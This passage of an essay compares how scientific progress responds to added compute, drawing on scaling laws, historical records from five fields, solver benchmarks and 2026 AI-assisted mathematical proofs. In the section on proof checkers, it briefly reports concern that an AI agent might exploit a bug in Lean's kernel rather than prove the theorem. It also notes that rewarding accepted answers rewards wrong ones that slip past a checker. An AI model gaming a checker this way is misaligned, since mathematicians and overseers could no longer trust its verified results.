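# Scientific domains with steep and flat returns to added computation

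## What returns to computation are and how they are measured

Computer predictions of a protein's three-dimensional shape went from rough guesses to often rivalling laboratory measurement within a few years of researchers training large neural networks on the problem. Climate modellers' computers have become many millions of times faster since the 1970s, but climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, is still uncertain by more than a degree Celsius.

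Returns to computation are the improvement in a stated measure of scientific progress when compute increases by a given multiple, usually tenfold. Compute means the amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. Returns are steep where a tenfold increase in compute noticeably improves the measure that matters to the field, and flat where it hardly does. Multiples are the natural unit because the amount of compute used has grown by multiples. According to estimates in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), OpenAI used about 4 × 10^21 FLOP to train its language model GPT-2, 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3 and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, or roughly 70 times more at each step.

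### Four uses of compute

Scientists can use compute to run simulations based on known equations. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and applies the physics of air and heat to each one, and oil companies do something similar with the equations for seismic waves in rock. More compute allows smaller boxes, but Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) point out in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* that doubling the resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times the calculation. Smaller boxes also don't correct for a missing equation or a bad starting measurement.

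Computation can also be used to search among candidates. If each player in a chess game has ten moves available, a program must examine 10,000 positions to look four turns ahead and a million to look six turns ahead. Each extra turn takes ten times as much computation as the one before. The number of candidates grows in a similar way in searches for a proof or a useful molecule. Searching helps only if the program can recognise a good candidate when it reaches one.

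Compute also goes into training learned models, programs whose behaviour comes from fitting to data rather than from hand-written equations. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its predictions match the examples. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, is a learned model. For such models, suitable training data can run short before compute does.

The newest use of compute is running AI systems that do a researcher's work, such as proposing ideas, writing code or proving theorems. Extra compute allows more copies of the system to run, or gives each copy more time to reason. The resulting research might be a better simulation or training method, so the value of this compute depends partly on the returns to compute in its other uses.

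Real projects mix these uses. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used trained networks to guide a search. A laboratory trains a model once but runs a search or simulation every time it wants an answer, so a claim of "ten times the compute" is ambiguous unless it specifies which use increased.

### The two standard curves

The simpler curve is

y = a + b log10(C)

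where y is performance, C is compute and a fixes the height of the line. The slope b is the gain from each tenfold increase. Going from 1 unit of compute to 10 adds as much as going from a million to ten million, a pattern called log-linear returns. Search gives one reason to expect it: if each tenfold increase lets a chess program look one turn further, and each turn adds about the same playing strength, the line follows.

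The other curve describes error, so lower is better:

L = L0 + kC^(-s)

In the equation L = L0 + kC^(-s), L0 is the error floor, the error that remains however much compute C is added. The rest, kC^(-s), is the reducible error. The constant k sets its size, and the exponent s sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. Plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, the reducible error is a straight line with slope −s. Researchers call a fitted curve of this kind a scaling law. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) fitted power laws to the loss of language models, which is their error in predicting text. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

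Halving the reducible error requires multiplying compute by a factor F such that F^(-s) = 1/2, which gives F = 2^(1/s). Small changes in s make enormous differences to F:

| Exponent s | Compute needed to halve the reducible error | Reducible error left after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 32% |
| 0.1 | about 1,000 times | 79% |
| 0.05 | about a million times | 89% |

Exponents near 0.5 occur in some studies. In simple statistical models, error typically falls as n^(-1/2) or n^(-1), where n is the number of examples (Hutter, *Learning Curve Theory*, 2021). *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) reports a median exponent of 0.495 in a benchmark of older methods such as regression and random forests. Both results are for added data, not added compute.

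Large language models are at the other end of the range. The compute exponent in the 2020 scaling-law paper is 0.05, so, as Forethought points out, loss in its graph falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises a millionfold. More recent fits in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), with the floor set near zero, give exponents of 0.073 for text and 0.144 for one type of model that also handles images. By the formula above, halving the error would take about 13,000 times the compute at 0.073 and about 120 times at 0.144.

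The two standard curves are hard to tell apart over a modest range. With s = 0.05 and no floor, the power law and the log-linear line differ by less than 3% of the starting error after a hundredfold increase in compute. After about nine tenfold increases, however, the line reaches zero error, while the power law still has more than a third of the starting error left.

The floor matters as much as the exponent. If a forecast has an error of 10 units and the floor is 8, halving the reducible part only lowers the total to 9. Floors can come from mislabelled data, from chance in the outcome being predicted, or from information that nobody collected. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that moving to new data or a new training method can change both the floor and the slope, so a floor is not always set by nature.

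A floor is hard to estimate because the data usually stop well above it. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reached one only on toy problems. Leaving the floor out of the fit does not solve the problem, because doing so can change the exponent. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports a change of nearly a factor of two for six models in the Pythia series, a family of language models. Including the floor gives an estimate that depends on the assumed shape of the curve, which is why *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) warns against treating a fitted floor as a measurement of the true one. Claims that a field has hit its floor therefore deserve suspicion unless there is an independent reason to expect a floor there.

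### How the measure changes the slope

Most published slopes describe a proxy measure, a score that is easy to compute and stands in for the goal. Loss is the best-studied example. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for tracking it in the form of perplexity, a rescaling of the same quantity. According to OpenAI's figures, listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Loss fell by less than a quarter while the models' abilities went from fluent conversation to original research.

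Capability can also improve while loss, its proxy, stays the same. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. In Anthropic's comparison, reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), three versions of Claude Sonnet with almost the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among models with published weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rises about 52% as fast as the best models' capability does. A plot of loss against compute would not show that part of the progress.

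Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often a language model's loss predicts its score on a given task. They reanalyzed an earlier group's results on 46 tasks, including reading comprehension and common-sense questions, for models trained at different scales. On 18 of the tasks (39%), scores closely followed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse as loss improved, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed low and then climbed abruptly.

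Seemingly minor experimental choices also affected the results. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, measuring loss on computer code instead of web text reversed which training data appeared better. Results on CommonsenseQA followed an up-and-down curve in one project and a clean scaling law in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

Lourie and colleagues plot task performance against loss, not compute, so their result doesn't challenge the smooth relation between compute and loss. The 39% also leaves out tasks that improve abruptly, even though their gains can be large. The data came from two existing projects, one of which used models of at most a billion parameters, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may make scaling more predictable. The result is a good reason to distrust extrapolation on an untested task, but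 the 39% is a poor basis for estimating how often extrapolation would fail for today's largest models.

The choice of axes and units can change how steep returns look, even when the measure is right. When OpenAI released its o1 model, it published charts in which accuracy on competition mathematics rose in a neat line against compute. The compute axis was logarithmic, so each equal step along it multiplied the compute by the same factor. In chess, Thompson and colleagues found that ten times the compute goes with 242 more points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. They also fitted a power law to the same ratings and got an exponent of 0.05, which looks as low as the figure for language-model loss. But Elo is already a logarithmic scale, on which 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one. A gain of 242 points multiplies the odds by about four, so in terms of odds the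 exponent is about 0.6.

Length of task is another unit that can transform a curve. Suppose a model gets each step of a job right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the job. The length at which it succeeds half the time is then

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% looks like a rounding error on a test of single steps, yet it extends H from about 69 steps to about 693. They tried this on a deliberately easy job, looking up numbers in a supplied list and keeping a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, and the larger ones lasted for many more steps. The formula is only a guide, because the models made more mistakes once their earlier mistakes were in view.

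This is a good reason to think that gains can be valuable even when scores look flat, but the gains still take just as much compute. When p is close to 1, halving the error per step doubles H. If that error follows a power law with s = 0.05, doubling the length of the job still takes a million times the compute.

Averages can hide slow progress on the cases people care about most. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) offers a theory of why. Suppose that the k-th most common pattern in the data appears with a frequency proportional to k^(-α), with α above 1, and that a model learns a pattern by seeing it in training. The chance that a pattern of frequency p is absent from D examples is (1 − p)^D, so the model learns most patterns more common than about 1 in D and few of the rarer ones. The remaining error is the combined frequency of those rarer patterns, which falls as D^(-(α−1)/α). With α = 2, the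 error falls as D^(-0.5). With α = 1.1, rare patterns make up far more of the total, and the error falls only as about D^(-0.09).

A single pattern that occurs once in a million examples has a 90% chance of being missed after 100,000 examples, a 37% chance after a million, and less than a 0.01% chance after ten million. The average score improves smoothly throughout, but someone who needs that one pattern is unlikely to benefit until the model has seen around a million examples. The theory is about data, not compute, and a model that has learned a general rule might handle a case it has never seen. Still, a good average score is weak evidence of how well a model handles record floods or unusual proteins.

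### Flat slopes and untested slopes

A slope is flat if somebody raised compute by a large factor and the measure barely moved. If nobody has tried this, the slope is unknown. The two situations are easy to confuse, but they call for opposite decisions about whether to pay for a larger run. With s = 0.05, tripling compute cuts the reducible error by only about 5%, which ordinary variation between runs could conceal. Lourie and colleagues found an example in BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. Scores showed no trend in one project because its models covered too narrow a range of loss, but they did show a trend in a project with a wider range.

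Measurements over a wide range can still miss the part of the curve where performance improves. *Learning Curves for Drug Response Prediction in Cancer Cell Lines* (2020) describes a learning curve that is flat at both ends, first where the model has too few examples to beat guessing and later where it approaches the lowest error it can reach. Data from either end alone would look flat. Some language tasks behave similarly, with performance staying flat before it rises suddenly. One explanation is that pass-or-fail scoring hides steady improvement until the model crosses the pass mark. However, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on two broad exams, the sudden rise below a certain loss remained when the scoring was continuous. Flat results from small models cannot rule out such a rise.

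Records of how much computation was used are often missing. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers from the protein-structure prediction contests and could extract compute figures for five. In weather forecasting, the obstacle was a lack of computing power. A common goal they cite, one-kilometre resolution with finer vertical layers, would have needed 2,000 times as much. The accuracy of such a model can only be extrapolated until a forecasting centre runs it routinely.

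A long period of slow improvement can also end. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Someone looking only at the earlier years could have concluded that the loss was approaching a floor. But the analysis plots loss against release date, so the change in slope alone doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

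## Five fields with long records of computing power and performance

Thompson and colleagues assembled the main historical record for comparing returns to computation across fields. They matched past performance with the computing power used to achieve it in computer chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein-structure prediction and oil exploration. They then fitted the log-linear equation y = a + b log10(C) to each field's data, where y is performance and C is computing power.

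### The five records

The chess record starts with Alex Bernstein's program of 1957, which played like a novice, and ends with Komodo 13.1 in 2019. Compute is measured as the number of positions a program examined per second. Ratings up to 2006 come from games against people, and later ones from a championship between programs, which by then were stronger than any human. Few early Go programmers recorded their computing power, so the Go fit starts in 1990.

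For weather, performance is measured by the average error in temperature forecasts from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The error in three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. Compute is measured by the capacity of NOAA's whole computer system, not the amount used for one forecast.

The protein results come from CASP, a recurring contest in which teams predict protein structures and the organisers compare the predictions with laboratory measurements. The score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100 (a perfect match). Thompson and colleagues used only the hardest category, proteins with no known relative to serve as a template, and had compute figures for just five entries.

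Oil companies use compute to turn reflected seismic waves into a picture of the rock, which helps them avoid drilling dry wells. Thompson and colleagues measured performance by the success rate of BP's exploratory offshore wells, grouped by year and depth. Companies drill the easiest sites first, so the researchers removed a downward trend over time before fitting the line.

In the results below, R² is the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for.

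| Field | Observations | Change per tenfold compute | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | +242 Elo | 0.88 |
| Go | 104 | +246 Elo | 0.49 |
| Three-day temperature forecast | 22 | error down 0.33°F | 0.94 |
| Protein structure | 5 | +6.7 GDT_TS points | 0.87 |
| BP's offshore drilling | 33 | +43 percentage points | 0.85 |

Forecasts four to seven days ahead improved at nearly the same rate, by 0.30 to 0.36 degrees per tenfold increase.

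### Exponential inputs and linear gains

In all five fields, then, equal steps in performance went with equal multiples of compute. People in these fields could easily overlook this because their compute was itself growing by a roughly constant factor each year. If compute starts at C0 and grows by a factor g each year, performance after t years is

y = a + b log10(C0) + b t log10(g)

which is a straight line in time. NOAA's computing power grew about 51% a year, or 0.18 of a tenfold increase. Multiplying by 0.33 gives an improvement of 0.06 degrees a year, or 2.7 degrees over the 45 years to 2017. The actual improvement was 2.8. Anyone watching the forecasts would have seen steady progress, even though each tenfold increase added more computing power than all the earlier ones together.

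Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of components on a chip roughly every two years, made this affordable. If compute stopped getting cheaper, the computers for the next third of a degree would cost ten times as much as those for the last. Thompson and colleagues worry about this because progress in chips has slowed.

The exact log-linear shape of the curve is less certain. Economists usually assume a power law, so Thompson and colleagues fitted that too and got exponents between 0.02 and 0.11. Compared with the log-linear fit, R² was lower for chess (0.80) but higher for Go (0.63). A straight line also can't continue forever in three of the fields. Nine more tenfold increases in computing power would take NOAA's forecast error from 3.0 degrees to zero, and neither a GDT_TS score nor a percentage drilling success rate can exceed 100.

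The group's website, Computer Progress, lists no newer version of the study. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), including Thompson, return to its chess and Go results. They point out that playing strength may have no upper limit, but the share of games won cannot exceed 100%. A cheap smartphone can already defeat a world champion at chess, so more compute adds almost nothing for someone who wants to beat people, though it may still add a lot for someone who wants to beat other programs.

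### How much of the slope comes from compute

A high R² is weak evidence here because computing power grew steadily over time. The calendar year alone accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of NOAA's computing power, 94% in BP's and 88% in chess. Any other input that grew steadily over the same decades, such as the number of weather satellites, could have produced a similar fit.

Thompson and colleagues tested for this by comparing each change in performance with the change in compute since the previous observation. The chess slope fell from 242 Elo to 93, and compute accounted for only 3% of the variation. The Go slope stayed much closer to its original value, at 209 Elo. The three-day forecast slope fell to 0.21 degrees, and the effects at four to seven days were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They note that the test is harsh because programmers may need years to make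 full use of a new machine. Still, the results weaken the case for attributing the original slopes to compute alone.

Thompson and colleagues mainly reply that their causal claim rests on experiments within each field, not on the regressions. NOAA's scientists, for instance, can let a forecast that has to finish in one hour run for two, which shows what a computer twice as fast would achieve. The results help determine whether NOAA gets money for new machines. Thompson's team adds that organisations probably wouldn't have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers that didn't help.

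These are good reasons to believe that compute improves performance, but they don't show how much. New computers tend to come with new software written to exploit them, and Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates implicitly include the effects of that software. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the same difficulty in AI, where training compute has grown while algorithms have improved.

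Where tests change only the compute, they show its effect more clearly, and in chess they support a steep slope. According to *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012), the computer scientist Ken Thompson (not the author of the five-field study) found that his program Belle gained about 200 Elo for each extra move it looked ahead. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses a formula for the modern program Stockfish in which the Elo gain is 143 times the natural logarithm of the speed-up, or about 329 Elo when the same program runs ten times as fast.

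Chess algorithms clearly improved, although a compute-only gain of 329 against a historical slope of 242 would, taken literally, leave no room for that improvement. Thompson and colleagues cite a test suggesting that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, whom IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to match. The two slopes come from different programs and pools of opponents, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't give the contribution of algorithms. In Go, *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that running AlphaGo on a cluster of machines added around 200 Elo, but without a figure for the extra compute, this can't confirm the 246.

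Protein structure prediction seems to improve much less when only computing power increases. Rosetta@home, which runs on volunteers' computers, generated more candidate structures for each protein without changing the method. Thompson and colleagues' regression table implies a gain of 0.3 points out of 100 per tenfold increase in computing power on the hardest proteins, while their text gives 3%. Even if the 3% means three full points, it is less than half the 6.7 points in the main fit. Most of the 6.7 points therefore probably reflect better methods, including the two versions of AlphaFold that supply two of the five observations. With so few observations, the 95% confidence interval is also wide, at about 2 to 11 points.

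The oil result is hard to rely on for other reasons. Thompson and colleagues set out to study four companies but dropped ExxonMobil and Total for lack of data and Chevron because its figures looked implausible. For BP, they estimate that success at a fixed level of compute fell by 14 percentage points a year as the good sites ran out. BP's growth in compute, at 43 points per tenfold increase, would have added back about 10 points a year. The two effects are large and opposite, and compute and time moved so closely together that the data can barely separate them. In the test on changes, the slope halves to 22 points. Better seismic modelling very likely helps drillers, but the 43-point estimate is not a reliable measure of how much.

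### Old programs on new machines

A more direct way to separate the effects of hardware and algorithms is to run old and new programs on old and new computers. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) did this for the satisfiability problem, or SAT, in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and looks for true or false values for its variables that make the whole formula true. Engineers and mathematicians can translate many other search problems into this form.

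Fichte and colleagues chose three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, then ran them on a 1999 Pentium III and a 2019 Xeon machine. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The average shares solved were:

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 26.3% | 40.0% |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 46.8% | 95.5% |

New hardware alone added about 14 percentage points, and new solvers alone added about 20. Together they added 69, so half of the total gain came from the combination. How much of the progress came from compute therefore depends on the solvers used. The new computer added 14 points with the old solvers and 49 with the new ones.

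The individual solvers differed even more. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old machine and 76 on the new one, while MapleSAT, which won a 2019 competition, went from 77 to 195. Modern solvers are tuned to modern hardware, which probably explains part of the difference. The 15-minute cut-off also matters, because a modest speed-up can bring many more problems within it. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware, but the margin is small. Old solvers on the new machine and new solvers on the old one tied at 124 problems, counting every problem that at least one solver in the group solved.

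*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports a similar dependence in language models, where better algorithms save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, studied programs that businesses use for planning. Linear programming finds the best value of some quantity, such as the lowest cost, subject to linear constraints. Mixed-integer programming also requires some variables, such as the number of trucks, to be whole numbers, which makes the search much harder.

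Koch and colleagues ran the same code on an old and a new desktop computer and found that hardware had become about 20 times faster. They then compared old and new solvers on the new computer and found that better algorithms had made linear programming about 9 times faster and mixed-integer programming about 50 times faster. Hardware and algorithms together made linear programming roughly 180 times faster and mixed-integer programming roughly 1,000 times faster.

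Those averages cover only problems that both generations could solve. Of 240 mixed-integer problems in a standard collection, 149 could not be solved by any old solver in a full day on the modern computer. The new solvers typically solved them in less than two minutes. A somewhat faster machine would not have helped the old solvers much, because they needed between 2 and 24 hours on only 14 problems. For most of the problems they could not solve, added compute had almost no effect until somebody found a better algorithm.

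Koch and colleagues did not calculate a speed-up factor for the unsolved problems because the result would depend on the time limit. Counting each unsolved problem as taking the full time allowed gives a factor of 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. Headline figures in this field therefore need care. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) repeats an estimate that mixed-integer solvers became 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015, excluding hardware gains. The period is different, but the large gap between this estimate and Koch's factor of 50 also suggests that the choice of problems and method matters a lot.

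A report by the US President's science advisers made a linear programming example famous. The mathematician Martin Grötschel described a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. He attributed a 1,000-fold speedup to hardware and a 43,000-fold speedup to algorithms. Sherry and Thompson, in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, warn against generalising from this one case. Grace's broader comparison, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware.

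### A survey of algorithms

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, looked for a more representative answer by studying 113 problems that computer science textbooks treat as important. They traced how the number of steps needed to solve each one had fallen. One example is finding the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. The first method, in 1977, took on the order of n³ steps for a list of n numbers. By 1982 researchers had reduced this to the order of n, and progress then stopped. For a list of a million numbers, that is a trillionfold improvement.

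About half of the problems saw little or no improvement, while 14% saw transformative gains, typically because a new method kept the number of steps from growing exponentially. For the rest, gains depended heavily on problem size. Algorithms improved faster than hardware for 18% of the problems at a size of a thousand, 30% at a million and 43% at a billion. Hardware improved smoothly, but algorithms improved in rare jumps, so an algorithm's past progress is a poor guide to when it will next improve.

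The survey measures worst-case running time and counts only exact solutions. It scores an improvement from one exponential running time to another as zero, so it would miss most of the practical progress in SAT and mixed-integer programming. But some problems have little room left for improvement. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) cites later work showing that about half of the problems already have algorithms whose running time nobody can improve by more than a constant factor.

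Accepting an approximate answer sometimes gets around such limits. Finding the exact shortest route through 85,900 stops once took 136 years of processor time, but an approximate method can handle 100,000 stops in minutes and find a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. Li and colleagues found large gains of this kind for only about 20% of 118 problems.

AI agents have since made the division between hardware and algorithms less clear, because they can use compute to find better algorithms. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) describes agents that started from five SAT solvers entered in a 2024 competition. Over dozens of rounds, the agents rewrote the code, checked that its answers were correct and measured its speed on the 2024 problems. The resulting solvers outperformed the human-designed winners of the 2025 competition.

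## Mathematics and other fields where answers can be checked cheaply

The agents that improved the SAT solvers could test each change by running the new program. When a test takes little time or compute, a model can make progress even if thousands of its attempts fail for each one that works, and extra compute lets it make more attempts. Mathematics has an unusually good test of this kind, and in 2026 AI systems used it to settle some of the field's most famous open problems.

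### The generate-and-check loop

A model proposes an answer, such as a proof, a formula or a piece of code, and a checker accepts or rejects it. The checker is a procedure that reliably determines, with little computation, whether an answer is right. It might verify a proof line by line, repeat a calculation exactly, or run the code and score the result. An accepted answer may end the search or become the starting point for another round of proposals. Developers can also train the model on accepted answers, which makes it more likely to produce good ones.

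If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with 1,000 independent attempts and 99.3% with 5,000.

Those 5,000 attempts will contain about five right answers and 4,995 wrong ones, so somebody still has to find the five. A fairly good checker is not enough. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

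p / (p + (1 − p)f)

| Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right, at p = 1/1,000 |
|---|---|
| All (no checker) | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% |

If only one proof in a thousand is right, a referee who passes every right proof and catches 99% of the wrong ones will still pass about ten wrong proofs for each right one. The same referee would serve a journal well if most submissions were right. Training a model by rewarding accepted answers adds to the problem, because it also rewards any wrong answers that get through.

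### Proof assistants

A proof assistant, which is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, brings f close to zero. Each step in such a proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. Most of the 2026 results below rely on Lean, a proof assistant introduced in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Lean's users share a large library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib, and every proof must pass a small core program called the kernel.

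Checking a long proof by hand is slow. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Anthropic's model Claude has since written a complete Lean version in 11 days, working largely autonomously. The Lean proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

Once a proof is written in Lean, checking it takes little computation. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis released in November 2026 has 17 million lines. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and another took just over three minutes on 64.

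Proof checkers are programs and can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in 2026 in bugs found in Lean's kernel and its rivals, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof, though Breitner had not seen an agent do this without being asked. Lean's developers recommend running several independently written checkers. If two checkers each missed 1 in 1,000 wrong proofs, and their mistakes were unrelated, only 1 wrong proof in a million would pass both. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

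Some mathematicians now wait for Lean to verify their proofs before they publish. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working on the equations of fluid flow, released three results in September 2026 but held back a fourth because its Lean verification was unfinished, according to the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026).

### From olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis

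Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was an early success. Its developers trained it on millions of problems stated in Lean and rewarded it for proofs that passed Lean's checks. For the hardest problems, it also generated variants and learned from them before trying the originals again. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the computation took days, while the students had nine hours. The *Nature* paper on the result appeared in November 2025, according to Lean's project timeline.

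AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, used a scoring program as its checker. Language models suggested changes to a piece of code, the scoring program ran each version, and the models then built on the best versions. One result was a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous method, known since 1969, needed 49.

FrontierMath, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI launched in 2024, consists of difficult original problems whose answers a program can check. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. By September 2026 models had reached 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). That score leaves little room to measure further improvement, so open problems are now a more informative test.

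In September 2026 OpenAI solved one of the most prestigious problems in mathematics, the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether smooth three-dimensional fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) concludes that it can. About 10,000 AI agents took part, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). People chose the targets, which included all the open Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize.

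Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's figures for the compute. The agents reached their proof after about 88 hours and 130 billion output tokens (words or pieces of words). Another model, GPT-6 Astra, needed 17 more hours for the Lean version. All the problems together used about 300 billion tokens, which Willison prices at $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public rates. That would put the Navier–Stokes share at about $6.5 million, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run.

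The 88 hours are not a reliable measure of what compute can do from scratch. OpenAI began after hearing rumours that others had solved two Millennium problems. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related questions for almost a year, partly with OpenAI's products. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not seen this work, but it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models.

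OpenAI followed in October with 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took, on average, very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. Most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

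That price excludes failed attempts. The model tried about 4,000 problems, or 17 for each one it fully solved. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, a full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000, still much less than a mathematician's annual salary. The checking was less complete than for Navier–Stokes. Only 42% of the problems came with a full Lean proof, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

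Faster algorithms for two standard problems in computer science appeared the same month. The first problem, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The second, APSP, is to find the shortest paths between all pairs of n points in a network. Many researchers had assumed that the exponents in the textbook running times, n² and n³, could not be lowered, and they used these assumptions to argue that other problems were hard too. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refute both assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995.

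Claude discovered the algorithm, which modifies a 1982 method for multiplying long, thin tables of numbers so that it skips work on unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified, strengthened and extended it, and Claude verified the main results in Lean. The two researchers had earlier tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed. Most of the ingredients were already in print, and Claude contributed a combination that worked. A model that makes many attempts seems well suited to discoveries of this kind.

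The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero. It limits how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from a simple estimate. The mathematician Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, on November 20, 2026. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) retells Alpöge's account, in which Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

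The work took months of repeated, expert-guided sessions, according to a *Quanta* report summarised in Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checkers had accepted it. Alpöge did not disclose how much compute the project used, a complaint made in Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026).

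Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Whether VP equals VNP is an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP question and had been open since the late 1970s. The result means that no method can compute a quantity called the permanent of a matrix using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the matrix's size. Both proofs have Lean versions.

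On December 2 Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which predicts the statistics of algebraic objects called class groups. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided a team of agents that produced the proof using an internal version of the company's Gemini 4 model. The main theorems passed a computer check, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026).

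### What more attempts buy

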